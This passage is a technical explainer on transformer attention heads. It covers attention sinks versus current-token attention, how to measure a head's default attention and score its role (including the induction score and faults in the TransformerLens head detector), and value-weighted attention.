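Diagonal attention is less common than sinks but not rare. Súkeník and colleagues counted the heads that put at least 40 percent of their attention on the current token when reading stories, Shakespeare, Wikipedia text and Python code. They found 6 percent of heads in GPT-2 medium, 9.5 percent in Gemma 7B and 0.6 percent in Llama 3.1 8B. In Llama, that is about six of 1,024 heads, but more than a tenth of the heads that are not sinks. These are not counts of fallbacks, because they include heads that always attend to the current token as well as those that do so only when they find no match.

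Diagonal attention also keeps tokens from becoming too similar through repeated mixing. When Súkeník and colleagues replaced the learned attention in Llama 3 8B with uniform attention, the token vectors became much more similar. A head's OV circuit can counteract this effect in principle, but few trained heads meet their condition for doing so. Since diagonal attention stops mixing as completely as a sink does, the need to limit mixing cannot by itself explain why sinks are so much more common.

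### What each pattern costs in weights

Súkeník and colleagues explain the difference by the size of the weights that each pattern requires. Take a text with a BOS token and *T* other tokens, each with its own direction at right angles to the others. To produce a sink, every query must score κ on the BOS key and 0 on all other keys. To produce a diagonal, every query must score κ on its own key and 0 on the others. The combined query-key matrices are

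$$W_{\text{sink}} = \kappa\,\mathbf{1}e_1^{\top}, \qquad W_{\text{diag}} = \kappa I$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, $e_1$ picks out the BOS token and *I* is the identity matrix. The sink matrix has rank one, since it tests for a single direction. The diagonal matrix has full rank, since it must tell every token from every other.

Weight decay on the separate query and key matrices amounts to a penalty on the sum of the singular values of their product, the factors by which the product stretches space along its main directions. The sink matrix has one nonzero singular value, κ√(*T* + 1), while the diagonal matrix has *T* + 1 singular values, each equal to κ. With *T* = 100, the penalty is therefore about 10κ for the sink and 101κ for the diagonal. If κ is 7 and we ignore the usual scaling of scores, the preferred token gets 92 percent of the attention in the last row under either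 pattern, but the penalty is about 70 for the sink and 707 for the diagonal.

This comparison leaves out the update that the diagonal writes. If the update isn't useful to later layers, it can harm the prediction, and the sink is better even where the diagonal would require few weights. If the update is useful, a model with a sink has to produce it in its MLP layer, which also requires weights. The theorems in the paper concern this second case, where the diagonal has an advantage.

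#### The backcopy task

One theorem compares the two patterns in a block with one attention head and one MLP layer. Each token is either a copying token, to which the block must add the preceding token's vector, or a dormant token, whose vector the block must double. Copying tokens attend to the preceding token under both patterns. Dormant tokens attend either to the BOS token, in which case the MLP layer does the doubling, or to themselves, in which case the head can do it.

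The theorem gives an upper bound on the cost of the sink solution and a lower bound on the cost of the diagonal solution. If the upper bound is below the lower bound, the sink solution must have the lower cost. For suitable wave-like position vectors, the sink solution's cost grows at most like log *T*, while the diagonal solution's cost grows in proportion to *T*.

Falling back on the current token requires larger weights as the text gets longer, because the head must rank neighboring positions in opposite orders for copying and dormant tokens. Suppose the same token occurs at positions *t* − 1 and *t*, so that the two occurrences differ only in their position vectors. At position *t*, a copying token's query must give position *t* − 1 the higher score, and a dormant token's query must give it to position *t*. Let *f*(*t*) be the score that position *t* gets from a dormant token's query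 minus the score it gets from a copying token's query. Then *f*(*t*) must exceed *f*(*t* − 1) by a fixed margin at every position, so over 100 positions *f* must rise by about 100 margins. Since all position vectors have the same length, only larger weights can produce such a range of scores.

Súkeník and colleagues also trained single blocks on this task. For texts longer than 100 tokens, with the number of position dimensions fixed, the cost grew roughly as *T* to the power 0.09 with a sink and 0.94 with a diagonal.

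#### Groups of similar tokens

The other theorem covers a more general kind of copying. Tokens come in *C* groups. Each dormant token consists of a direction that it shares with its group and an individual part of relative length δ. A copying token collects the average of the earlier tokens in its group, much as the last piece of a word might collect the earlier pieces. To attend to itself, a dormant token has to distinguish itself from near-copies in the same group, so the head has to magnify the individual parts. The sink is cheaper if

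$$12\,C + \frac{5\sqrt{d}\,(C + r_\eta)}{\kappa} < \frac{r_{\text{eff}}}{\delta^2}$$

Here *d* is the size of the token vectors, $r_\eta$ is the number of dimensions the individual parts span, and $r_{\text{eff}}$ measures how evenly the differences within groups spread over those dimensions. The theorem also requires that δ is at most one half, that the group directions are nearly at right angles, and that the size of each update is within a set tolerance of its target, where the tolerance is between 5 and 25 percent.

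For example, let *C* = 3, *d* = 100, κ = 10, $r_\eta$ = 20 and $r_{\text{eff}}$ = 15. The left side is 36 + 115 = 151 and the right side is 15/δ². At δ = 0.3 the right side is 167, so the sink is more efficient. At δ = 0.5 the right side is 60, and the theorem no longer determines whether the sink is more efficient.

Súkeník and colleagues have not proved that the diagonal ever requires less than the sink, because their lower bound on what the sink requires leaves out what it takes to produce the update. Their bounds do suggest that a diagonal might have an advantage when tokens differ clearly from one another and the update is useful in many dimensions.

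#### How far the theory reaches

The proofs cover models that have one head per layer and add position vectors to the token vectors. They also assume that training finds solutions with small weights. Weight decay cannot be the whole reason for sinks, since Gu and colleagues found sinks in models trained without it.

The most serious gap is rotary encoding, which Llama and Gemma use. The paper only sketches an extension to it, and the diagonal may be much cheaper there. Barbero and colleagues, in the 2024 paper on rotary encoding, give every token the same query and the same key, a vector ψ. The encoding then rotates each two-dimensional part $\psi_k$ of this vector by an angle $g_k$ per token, so that the score between positions *i* and *j* becomes

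$$s_{ij} \propto \sum_k \lVert \psi_k \rVert^2 \cos\big((i-j)\,g_k\big)$$

This is largest when *i* = *j*. The head doesn't need to tell tokens apart by their content, so a query-key matrix of very low rank can be enough if all tokens share a component that the matrix can read.

Gemma 7B appears to use something close to this. For one token in a first-layer diagonal head, the score on itself is 157, out of a maximum of 204 for queries and keys of those lengths, and the score on the preceding token is 77. The way margins accumulate in the backcopy task also depends on added position vectors, and they need not accumulate when scores depend on distance. The cost argument is therefore more convincing for GPT-2 than for Llama or Gemma. The counts of diagonal heads are inconclusive, because the two rotary models have the highest and the lowest share.

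### Models that exclude the current token

If a token's attention to itself adds little beyond what the residual stream and MLP layers can supply, a model trained without it should do about as well. Shi, Gao and colleagues tested this with BERT in *SparseBERT* (2021). They first had the model learn the importance of each attention position during training, and the diagonal, where each token attends to itself, was the least important. They then trained BERT with the diagonal masked. Its average score on the GLUE language tests was 80.3, compared with 79.7 for ordinary BERT and 79.4 for a version with randomly dropped attention positions. They attribute the result to the residual connection, which already carries the token's own information forward. *Bird-Eye Transformers for Text Generation Models* (2022) also reports better results on translation and language modeling with the diagonal masked.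 *Fast and Accurate Deep Bidirectional Language Representations for Unsupervised Learning* (2020) had used the same mask for a different purpose, to predict every token at once without letting any position see its own token.

A mask makes self-attention impossible. Zhai (2026), in *Exclusive Self Attention*, instead allows it but removes what it would write. The method, XSA for short, subtracts from the head's output $o_i$ the part that lies along the current token's value:

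$$z_i = o_i - \frac{o_i \cdot v_i}{\lVert v_i \rVert^2}\, v_i$$

If a head attends only to the current token, then $o_i = v_i$ and the result under XSA is zero. Attending only to the current token therefore turns the head off, which is why Zhai describes XSA as an implicit attention sink.

XSA also removes more than the current token's contribution, as *Looped Diffusion Transformer* (2026) points out. Suppose the current token's value is (1, 0), another token's value is (0.6, 0.8), and each gets half the attention. The output is (0.8, 0.4). Removing only the current token's contribution would leave (0.3, 0.4), but XSA leaves (0, 0.4) because it also removes the part of the other token's value that points in the same direction as the current token's value.

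Zhai trained models with and without XSA on 100 billion tokens. With XSA, average accuracy on eight tests rose from 53.2 to 53.5 percent at 0.7 billion parameters, from 56.2 to 57.2 percent at 1.3 billion, and from 58.1 to 59.4 percent at 2.7 billion. XSA's advantage in loss grew with the length of the training texts. The advantage remained when both models also had learned sink tokens, which suggests that XSA does more than give heads a default place to put their attention.

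Zhai's motivation was that head outputs in an ordinary model closely resemble the current token's value, increasingly so in later layers. This resemblance alone doesn't show widespread self-attention, because a head's values within one text tend to resemble each other. Basavaraj and Kumar (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Attention Surgery*, therefore also compared the output with the value of a randomly chosen earlier token. In GPT-2, on texts of up to 512 tokens, the average cosine similarity was 0.48 with the token's own value and 0.30 with an earlier token's. Across nine models, this background similarity to an earlier token's value accounted for 48 to 63 percent of the similarity to the token's own value.

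They also trained a model of 51 million parameters from eight random starts, and let it learn how much of the component to remove. Removal lowered the loss by 0.0029, while the same procedure with a fixed arbitrary direction made no detectable difference. The gain is tiny but depends on the direction, although the comparison isn't quite even because the token's own value, unlike the arbitrary direction, changes from position to position.

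These experiments make it likely that a model can learn to do without attention from a token to itself. An ordinary trained model may still use this attention, because its later layers were trained with the resulting updates present.

### Telling a fallback from a function

A heavy diagonal can mean that a head's trigger is absent and the head is falling back on the current token, or that its function is to transform the current token. If the diagonal is a fallback, self-attention should drop when the trigger appears. An apostrophe head that Barbero and colleagues describe in the 2024 paper shows a similar drop, though it falls back on the BOS token rather than the current token. The BOS token scores about 2, other tokens score around zero or below, and an apostrophe directly before the current token scores about 7, which gives the apostrophe roughly 150 times the weight of the BOS token.

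The comparison has to use positions equally far into the text, because self-attention also falls as more tokens become visible. If the current token has an attention score of 4 and all others have 0, it gets 74 percent of the attention among 20 tokens but 22 percent among 200, even when no trigger is present. If self-attention stays high on every kind of text, as in Gemma's diagonal heads, either the head's function is to transform the current token or none of the texts contain its trigger.

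The resemblance between a head's output and the token's own value is a poor guide to whether later layers use that output. Basavaraj and Kumar removed the own-value component from one head at a time in trained models and measured the change in loss. The rank correlation between the resemblance and the effect of removal was 0.46 in GPT-2 but zero in Pythia-2.8B, even though the effects in Pythia were fairly consistent between two halves of the test texts. Subtracting only $\alpha_{ii} v_i$ would isolate self-attention, whereas projecting out the own-value component also deletes contributions from other tokens. If the loss rises, the update matters, but attention to the current token may still be a fallback in the sense of a soft switch, where the head performs a second function whenever its main trigger is absent.

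In the first layer, a head can in effect attend to itself without putting much attention on the diagonal, because earlier copies of the current token supply the same or nearly the same value. The head that attends to every earlier "Democratic" is an example. Barbero and colleagues prove in the 2024 paper that a head without positional information cannot favor the current token over an identical earlier one, so with one earlier copy its self-attention stays below one half. If the current token appears four times and each occurrence gets 0.2 of the attention, the diagonal shows 0.2, but the token's value makes up 0.8 of the mixture. Adding up the attention to all copies of the current token is therefore a better measure for first-layer heads. In later layers, the copies contain information from their different contexts, so attention to an earlier copy may bring in something that the current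 token lacks.

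## Measuring default attention and scoring a head's role

Averaging a head's attention over all positions mixes its default attention with its function, so the two need separate measurements. To name a head's function, an analyst needs to know how much attention goes to the first token and the current token by default, and how much goes to the function's target at positions where a target exists.

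### Choosing the inputs

The usual test for induction heads runs the model on *N* random tokens followed by the same *N* tokens in the same order. In the first copy, almost no token has occurred before, so an induction head rarely has a match. In the second copy, every token has an earlier occurrence, and the head's target is the position right after that occurrence. The same input therefore shows how the head attends with and without a match.

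Versions of the test differ mainly in length. *Induction Head Origins of SLAM-ASR Speech Recognition Models* (2026) and *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) put a BOS token first and repeat 50 random tokens, averaging over 40 and 30 such inputs respectively. *What Survives the Reset* (2026) uses 16 inputs with 128 tokens per copy, and *HeadMem* (2026) uses eight inputs with 200 tokens per copy. The test does not depend on what the tokens mean, so *What Survives the Reset* can also apply it to models given new token vectors.

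The random tokens should have reasonably well-trained vectors. Models have poorly trained vectors for the rarest tokens, so a head may fail to match such a token for reasons unrelated to its role. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* draws random tokens from the middle of the vocabulary to avoid special tokens. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) draws them from the first 20,000 of GPT-2's 50,257 entries, because later entries tend to be rarer.

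Default attention can be lower in the second copy just because more tokens are visible there, so comparing the two copies is slightly unfair. A better control is an input of 2*N* different random tokens. The analyst can then compare positions *N* + 1 to 2*N* in the two inputs, where the only difference is whether the current token has occurred before.

The analyst also needs ordinary text, because random tokens cannot show how often a trigger occurs in real text. Random tokens also contain almost no grammar, so a head that links objects to their verbs will appear inactive on them. Luger and colleagues compute their induction score on ordinary text by averaging attention over cases of literal repetition. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, they found that induction heads in early layers often copy literally, while those in the middle layers match more loosely. One head attends from "gleam" to the line break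 after "dream" because it matches the vowel sound. The score misses such matches, so a low score is not evidence that a head has no function.

### Including the BOS token

Models trained with a BOS token at the front need one in the test input too, because their sinks can disappear without it. For a model trained without a BOS token, the choice is less clear. Leaving it out keeps the input close to the training data, but default attention then falls on an ordinary word, so high attention to the first position may reflect either the default or attention to that word in particular. Adding it separates the two, but the model has not seen such input in training.

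TransformerLens, a software library for inspecting and changing activations inside language models, normally adds the token. It does so even for models trained without one, because heads tend to use the first position as a resting state, according to TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/HookedTransformer.py* (2026). Version 2.11 stopped adding the token by default for Qwen models, according to the library's *Releases*.

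The setting also applies only to text. If the analyst passes in token numbers, as is natural for random tokens, the library uses them unchanged, so the analyst has to include the BOS token. Printing the tokens that the model received is a useful check. An added BOS token moves every other token one position to the right, so an analyst who counted positions in the text alone will read the wrong rows.

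A missing BOS token affects some roles more than others. An induction head's target is the position after an earlier token, so it is never the first position, and leaving the first column out of a score removes no induction targets, with or without a BOS token. A duplicate-token head attends to earlier copies of the current token. Without a BOS token, its correct target is the first position when the first token occurs again. Attention there could be the head's function or the default, and a score that leaves out the first column excludes it in either case. With 50 random tokens per copy, this affects one query in 50, but in a short sentence it may affect the only repetition.

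The first token, whatever it is, also gets an unusual vector, with the massive activations that produce the sink. The post *massive activations and why less than bos greater than is* describes getting a vector for a single token by running the model on a BOS token followed by that token and taking the vector at the second position. This works better than giving the model the token alone. An induction test without a BOS token has a similar problem with its first random token. The previous-token head has to read that token's identity from an unusual vector, so the later match may fail.

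### Three numbers for each head

Let *Q* be the set of query positions that the analyst keeps, and let position 1 be the BOS token. Three averages describe the default:

$$B = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{i \in Q} \alpha_{i1}, \qquad C = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{i \in Q} \alpha_{ii}, \qquad R = \frac{1}{|Q|}\,\#\{i \in Q : \alpha_{i1} \ge 0.9\}$$

*B* is the BOS share and *C* is the current-token share. *R* is the rate of near-total default, the fraction of queries at which the BOS token gets at least 90 percent of the attention. For a head that defaults to the current token, the analyst can compute the same rate with $\alpha_{ii}$.

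*Q* should leave out the earliest queries, which can attend to little besides the BOS token and themselves. A head that spreads its attention evenly gives each visible token a weight of 1/*i* at the *i*-th position. Over an input of 10 tokens, the first token and the current token each average 29 percent, although the head prefers neither. Over 100 tokens, each still averages 5 percent. If *Q* starts at position 64, an even spread gives no token more than 1.6 percent, so a larger share reflects a preference. Ran-Milo and colleagues dealt with this in GPT-2 by averaging only over the second half of each text.

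The rate is necessary because very different heads can have the same BOS share. Suppose one head puts 0.95 of its attention on the BOS token at half of the queries and 0.05 at the others, while another puts 0.5 on it at every query. Both have a BOS share of 0.5, but the first has a rate of 50 percent and looks as if it responds to a trigger, while the second has a rate of zero and shows no sign of switching in its BOS column.

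The cutoff of 0.9 is a convention. A head that puts 0.88 of its attention on the BOS token whenever it is idle has a rate of zero, so it helps to plot the distribution of attention weights before choosing a cutoff. Gu and colleagues count a head as having a sink at 0.3, and Barbero and colleagues at 0.8, but they apply these cutoffs to the head's average attention rather than to single queries. A head can pass either one without any query above 0.9.

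### A census of Mistral-7B

In November 2026, *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* reported such measurements for all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B. They cover 102,400 queries in 100 windows of 2,048 tokens, taken from four novels.

| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Share of all attention on sinks | 60 percent |
| The same at layer 2 | 84 percent |
| The same at layers 0 and 13 | 35 to 39 percent |
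| Share of the remaining attention on the query's own token | 7.2 percent |
| Share of the remaining attention on the previous token | 8.1 percent |
| Queries with at least 90 percent on sinks, quartiles over heads | 0.4, 3.8 and 22.6 percent |

The current token receives 7.2 percent of the attention that remains after excluding the sinks, which is only about 3 percent of all attention. This share varies across heads, and for 69 of them the current token is the largest single category of the remaining attention.

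Near-total default is uncommon in most heads. The quartiles in the last row show that half of the heads reach the 90 percent level at no more than 3.8 percent of queries. A few permanently idle heads can't explain the high average either. Even if the most idle quarter of the heads put all their attention on sinks, the rest would have to average 46 percent for the overall share to reach 60 percent. Many heads in Mistral-7B thus put a large share of their attention on the sinks while also attending elsewhere, so classifying every head as either working or resting is too simple for this model.

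These figures depend on a broad definition of a sink. The census counts the BOS token, the first 64 positions of each window, every newline, and any token that gets more than 5 percent of the attention in a window. Some of this attention is probably not default attention. For a query at position 128, half of the visible positions count as sinks, so a head that spreads its attention evenly would appear to put half of it on sinks. A name that a head reads throughout a passage could get more than 5 percent of the attention and be excluded from the head's measured function. Counting every newline is also doubtful, because later newlines have residual-stream vectors of ordinary length. At layer 2, the first newline's vector is 712 times as long as the median token's, and the BOS token's is 614 times as long.

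The 60 percent is therefore not comparable with a BOS share, even though it is close to the 57 percent that Vig and Belinkov found for the first token in GPT-2 small. An analyst comparing models should report attention to the BOS token and attention to the other sinks as separate percentages.

The census also sorted the remaining attention into twelve categories, such as the previous token, the tokens two to eight places back, and the token after an earlier copy of the current one. It then classified each head by how much of that attention fell in its largest category. One head was nearly pure, 18 were mixed and 1,005 were diffuse. In the median head, the largest category held 23 percent.

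The 1,005 heads that appear to have no clear role may still have one, because the result depends on how finely the categories divide the text. When the census merged the twelve categories into four families, 191 heads counted as attending almost only to nearby tokens. Averages over all queries also hide roles that apply at few queries. If a head puts all its attention on the induction target at 5 percent of queries and spreads it over other tokens at the rest, its average share for induction is only 5 percent. To find such a head, the analyst has to look at the queries where the role applies.

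### The induction score

Let *T* be the set of queries whose token has occurred before, and let τ(*i*) be the position right after the previous occurrence. The induction score is

$$I = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{i \in T} \alpha_{i,\tau(i)}$$

When a sequence of *N* different tokens is repeated once, τ(*i*) is *i* − *N* + 1, so the score is the average attention weight along the induction stripe. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues, 2026) and *Induction Head Origins of SLAM-ASR Speech Recognition Models* both use this form. They average over *N* − 1 queries, leaving out the last token of the second copy, whose target would be the first token of that same copy.

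The score ignores the first copy, so where the head attends when it has no match doesn't affect it. If the head still attends to the BOS token from the second copy, the score drops, as it should, because the head isn't attending to its target even though the trigger is present.

The score needed to identify an induction head depends on the length of the input. With a BOS token and 50 tokens per copy, a head that spreads its attention evenly scores 0.014, and with 1,000 tokens per copy it scores 0.0007. A longer input also lowers the score of a real induction head. Suppose that, before the softmax, the match has an attention score of 8, the BOS token has 6, and all other tokens have 0. The match gets 0.86 of the attention among 100 other tokens, but only 0.55 among 2,000, even though the head's weights are the same. A fixed cutoff such as 0.5 is therefore stricter on longer inputs.

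Bajaj and colleagues used 1,000 tokens per copy and report average scores of 0.54 for Mistral-7B, 0.45 for Gemma 2 9B, 0.34 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen2.5 7B, all without instruction tuning. These averages are hard to explain. The standard deviation for Llama is only 0.05, which would mean most of its heads put about a third of their attention on the induction target. Yet Barbero and colleagues found that 46 percent of the same model's heads put more than 0.8 of their attention on the BOS token on typical prompts. Repeated lists may engage more heads than typical prompts do, but they are unlikely to engage nearly all heads equally. Until someone explains the discrepancy, these averages are weak evidence about how many heads perform induction.

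The score also measures only where an induction head attends, and the head must then copy the token it attends to. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) therefore pairs the score with a measure of how much the head's output raises the prediction of the right token. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), which looks for the training examples that produce induction heads, got worse results when it used the attention pattern alone.

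### The TransformerLens head detector

TransformerLens includes a head detector that compares a head's attention pattern with a detection pattern, a table that marks where a head with a given role should attend. It has built-in detection patterns for previous-token, duplicate-token and induction heads. For induction, it marks every earlier copy of the current token and then shifts the marks one position to the right.

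TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.head_detector module* offers two measures of similarity. Write *A* for the attention pattern, *D* for the detection pattern and *n* for the number of positions. In the code shown in TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/head_detector.py* (2026), they are

$$\text{mul} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} A_{ij} D_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} A_{ij}}, \qquad \text{abs} = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i,j} \lvert A_{ij} - D_{ij}\rvert$$

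The "mul" measure gives the share of all attention that falls on the marked cells. The "abs" measure lowers the score for missing attention and for attention in unmarked cells. The documentation recommends "mul" for quick exploration and "abs" for testing precise predictions. For example, if an analyst predicts that a head puts 0.2 on one position and 0.8 on another, the "abs" score is higher when the head matches these weights. The "mul" score with both cells marked is the same if the two weights are reversed.

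Two options exclude the BOS token and the current token. Under "mul", they set the first column or the diagonal of *A* to zero before both sums. Under "abs", they set the differences in those cells to zero. The default is "mul" without exclusions.

#### A worked example

An input made up of a BOS token, 50 different random tokens and the same 50 again has 101 positions. The detector marks 50 target cells, one for each token in the second copy. Each of the 101 rows of the attention pattern sums to 1, so the total attention is 101.

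The table shows the scores of four invented heads. In the second copy, the weak head puts 1 percent of its attention on the target and 99 percent on the BOS token. Before that, it attends only to the BOS token. The idle head always attends to the BOS token. The other two heads put all their attention on the target in the second copy and differ only in where they attend before it. The BOS row is the same for every head because the BOS token can attend only to itself.

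| Measure | Ideal head that rests on BOS | Weak head | Idle head | Ideal head that rests on itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction score | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| "mul" | 0.495 | 0.005 | 0.000 | 0.495 |
| "mul", BOS excluded | 1.00 | 1.00 | undefined | 0.50 |
| "mul", BOS and current token excluded | 1.00 | 1.00 | undefined | 1.00 |
| "abs" | 0.495 | −0.485 | −0.495 | 0.495 |
| "abs", BOS excluded | 1.00 | 0.510 | 0.505 | 0.505 |
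| "abs", BOS and current token excluded | 1.00 | 0.510 | 0.505 | 1.00 |

Without exclusions, the "mul" score is 50/101, or about 0.50, for an ideal induction head that attends to the BOS token when it has no target. This head does everything an induction head should do, but it loses half its score because half of the rows have no target.

Excluding the BOS token corrects this but creates a worse problem. The ideal head now scores 50/50, or 1.0. The weak head's attention to its targets adds up to only 0.5, but the denominator contains nothing else, so it scores 0.5/0.5, also 1.0. The idle head's score is undefined, because it is zero divided by zero. With the BOS token excluded, "mul" measures how selective a head is with its attention to other tokens. This can be useful, for instance when searching for a head that an earlier neuron keeps switched off, but it does not show whether the head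 puts 1 percent or 100 percent of its attention on the target.

"Abs" does separate the weak head from the ideal one. The weak head misses each target by 0.99, which adds up to 49.5 and gives a score of 1 − 49.5/101, or about 0.51. The idle head misses each target by 1 and scores about 0.505. These scores should be nearly equal, and they are. But 0.5 looks like a moderate score, even though the idle head never attends to the target. Both scores are this high because the detector treats the 51 rows without a target as perfect matches.

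This floor depends on the input. If only 10 of the 101 rows had a target, the idle head would get 0.90 under "abs" with the BOS token excluded, and the ideal head that defaults to the BOS token would get 0.10 under "mul" without exclusions. Repetitions are less regular in ordinary text, so neither score has a fixed meaning there.

The excluded tokens must include the one the head attends to by default. With only the BOS token excluded, "abs" gives the head that defaults to the current token a score of 0.505, the same as the idle head, although it attends perfectly to every induction target. It scores 1.0 only if the analyst also excludes the current token. Under "mul", excluding the current token has the same weakness as excluding the BOS token, because a head with 1 percent of its attention on the target and 99 percent on the current token would score 1.0.

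#### What to report

The induction score in the table's top row avoids these problems. It orders the heads correctly, does not depend on where they attend by default, and needs no exclusions. The same approach works for other roles. The analyst selects the queries where the role applies, averages the attention to the target over only those queries, and reports *B*, *C* and *R* next to the result.

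It is best to compute the default shares separately for queries with and without the trigger. The ideal head that attends to the BOS token by default has an induction score of 1.00, and its BOS share falls from 1.00 without the trigger to zero with it. The weak head has an induction score of 0.01, and its BOS share falls only from 1.00 to 0.99. These numbers clearly distinguish the two heads, but they measure only attention, so the analyst still has to check the head's output by weighting the values or by ablation.

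#### Faults and pitfalls in the detector

The April 2026 code has two faults that can produce wrong scores without an error message. One occurs when the analyst passes a list of texts with one of the built-in pattern names. The function scores each text but ignores the exclusion options, the choice of measure and the choice of heads, and returns averaged "mul" scores for all heads. Both ideal heads in the example would get 0.495, even if the analyst had asked for "abs" with both exclusions. Scoring the texts one at a time and averaging the results avoids this.

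The other fault is that exclusions under "mul" overwrite the attention pattern passed to the detector, which matters when the analyst reuses stored activations. After a call that excludes the BOS token, the stored BOS column is all zeros for every head the call scored, so any BOS share computed from it is also zero. A second "mul" call without exclusions then gives the ideal head that rests on the BOS token a score of 1.00 instead of 0.495. The analyst should compute the default shares first or give the detector a copy. The "abs" measure leaves the stored pattern unchanged.

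Later versions of TransformerLens may behave differently. The May 2026 code organizes the library's files differently, and its developers planned further bug fixes after the release of version 3.0. A quick test is to score one text by itself and then in a list of one, with the same exclusions, which should give the same result.

The detector has other properties that can mislead, though they are not faults. It marks the position after every earlier copy of a token, whereas the induction score above uses only the latest copy. If a token has occurred three times before, its row has three marked cells, each with a value of 1. An attention row sums to 1, so no head can match all three, and "abs" lowers the score of even a perfect induction head. If a token occurs twice in a row, the second occurrence is its own induction target, and excluding the current token removes that target.

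The detector also takes text as input, not token IDs. When the analyst turns random tokens into text, the tokenizer may split that text into different tokens, and the two copies may no longer line up. This is less likely with common English words that are single tokens, which Bajaj and colleagues used in their recall experiments.

### How labels depend on the scoring

An analyst who labels heads by raw attention will mostly label their defaults. COAI Research's tutorial *induction heads* sorts the heads of Llama 3.2 1B this way and finds 510 "first token" heads, 22 "current token" heads and 12 "previous token" heads. The model has only 512 heads, so some must have more than one label. We can learn from the 510 "first token" labels that this model has strong sinks, but almost nothing about what its heads do when they find a match.

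Even scores that avoid default attention can produce different labels. In 2023, Wang and colleagues published widely used labels for the heads in GPT-2 small that help it complete a sentence with the right one of two names. Yamagiwa and colleagues revised some of these labels using scores from 128 inputs, each with 100 random tokens repeated once. They kept most of the existing labels and gave the induction label to any unlabeled head among the ten with the highest induction scores.

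| Head | Induction score | Label from 2023 | Revised label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 5, head 1 | 0.936 | None | Induction |
| Layer 5, head 5 | 0.927 | Induction | Induction |
| Layer 6, head 9 | 0.925 | Induction | Induction |
| Layer 7, head 10 | 0.914 | None | Induction |
| Layer 7, head 2 | 0.849 | None | Induction |
| Layer 10, head 1 | 0.474 | Backup name mover | Backup name mover |
| Layer 9, head 9 | 0.458 | Name mover | Name mover |
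| Layer 9, head 6 | 0.437 | Name mover | Name mover |
| Layer 5, head 0 | 0.425 | None | Induction |
| Layer 10, head 7 | 0.367 | Negative name mover | Negative name mover |
| Layer 5, heads 8 and 9 | Below 0.367 | Induction | None |

Only two of the four original induction heads kept the label, and four others gained it. The original labels could still be right. Wang and colleagues described what heads do in one kind of sentence, where heads 8 and 9 of layer 5 may well help to find a repeated name. The random-token score measures how consistently a head performs literal induction on any tokens, so a head can score low and still matter for the task.

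The revision labeled head 0 of layer 5 an induction head, with a score of 0.425, but did not relabel three heads with higher scores because they already had names from the other task. A reader who sees only the label "name mover" would not expect those three heads to put more than 40 percent of their attention on the induction target when tokens repeat.

Other rules would select different heads from the same scores. *What Survives the Reset* calls a head an induction head if its induction score exceeds 0.3. By that rule, GPT-2 small has at least ten. A cutoff of 0.5 would leave five, and it is a natural choice because no head scores between 0.474 and 0.849.

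*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* uses a relative cutoff instead. A head must be above the 95th percentile both for attention to the induction target and for copying. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct has 1,024 heads, so about 51 are above the 95th percentile of any score, even if none performs induction. Only seven heads pass both tests, so most of those that pass the attention test do not stand out for copying. A list of scores is more useful than a list of labels because readers can apply their own cutoff.

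Yamagiwa and colleagues' revised duplicate-token labels replace head 10 of layer 0 with head 5 of the same layer, which has the highest duplicate-token score, 0.703. Averaged over the whole input, head 5 also puts 0.639 of its attention on the current token, the other default. If the duplicate-token score averages over the second copy, as is usual, the head can put at most 0.30 of its attention on the current token there. To average 0.639 over both copies, it must then put at least 0.98 on the current token in the first copy. This fits a head that attends to the current token by default and moves most of its attention to the earlier copy once tokens repeat.

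Head 1 of layer 0 kept its duplicate-token label with a score of only 0.133. Its average attention to the current token is 0.918, so even in the second copy, at least 0.84 of its attention must go to the current token, about six times as much as to the earlier copy. By these scores, "current-token head" would describe it better. But both heads are in the first layer, where moving attention from the current token to an earlier copy may hardly change the head's output.

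## Checking what the head writes and what it contributes

A head with an induction score of 0.9 attends to the right token, but it may still contribute little, because the value vector at that token is short or later layers don't use what the head writes. *Deneb-Vritra* (Khan, P and Shaik, 2026) studied a model with 448 heads that chooses among written answer options. The rank correlation between a head's attention to the options' names and the effect of removing that head was only 0.01.

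### Weighting attention by value

Value-weighted attention takes the size of the values into account. Elhage and colleagues used the length of the value vector itself. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) had measured the length after the output matrix. The two versions are

$$\alpha_{ij}\,\lVert v_j \rVert \qquad \text{and} \qquad \alpha_{ij}\,\lVert W_O v_j \rVert$$

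The second measure is closer to what reaches the residual stream because it accounts for the output matrix, which lengthens some directions and shortens others. *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (2026) uses this measure to compare 67 models on 850 documents.

In GPT-2 medium's median head, the vector from the BOS token is about one twentieth as long as the vectors from other tokens. The table below applies that ratio to a head that puts 0.9 of its attention on the BOS token and 0.1 on a matching token, and compares that head with one that defaults to the current token.

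| Default of the head | Attended token | Attention | Length of $W_O v_j$ | Value-weighted attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BOS token | BOS token | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.045 |
| BOS token | Matching token | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Current token | Current token | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Current token | Matching token | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

In the first head, the BOS token contributes less than half as much as the match, although it gets nine times the attention. It would need about 95 percent of the attention to contribute as much as the match.

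Kobayashi and colleagues used this measure to test whether BERT's attention to its separator tokens is a no-op. On Clark and colleagues' Wikipedia segments, the separators contributed little despite their heavy attention weights. The rank correlation between a separator's attention weight and the length of its vector was −0.69, compared with −0.06 for ordinary words. The separator's vector tends to be shorter where it gets more attention, as we would expect of a no-op.

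Common words also had shorter vectors than rare ones, so a head whose function is to find commas or the word "the" may look faint in a value-weighted pattern, even if later layers use the little it writes.

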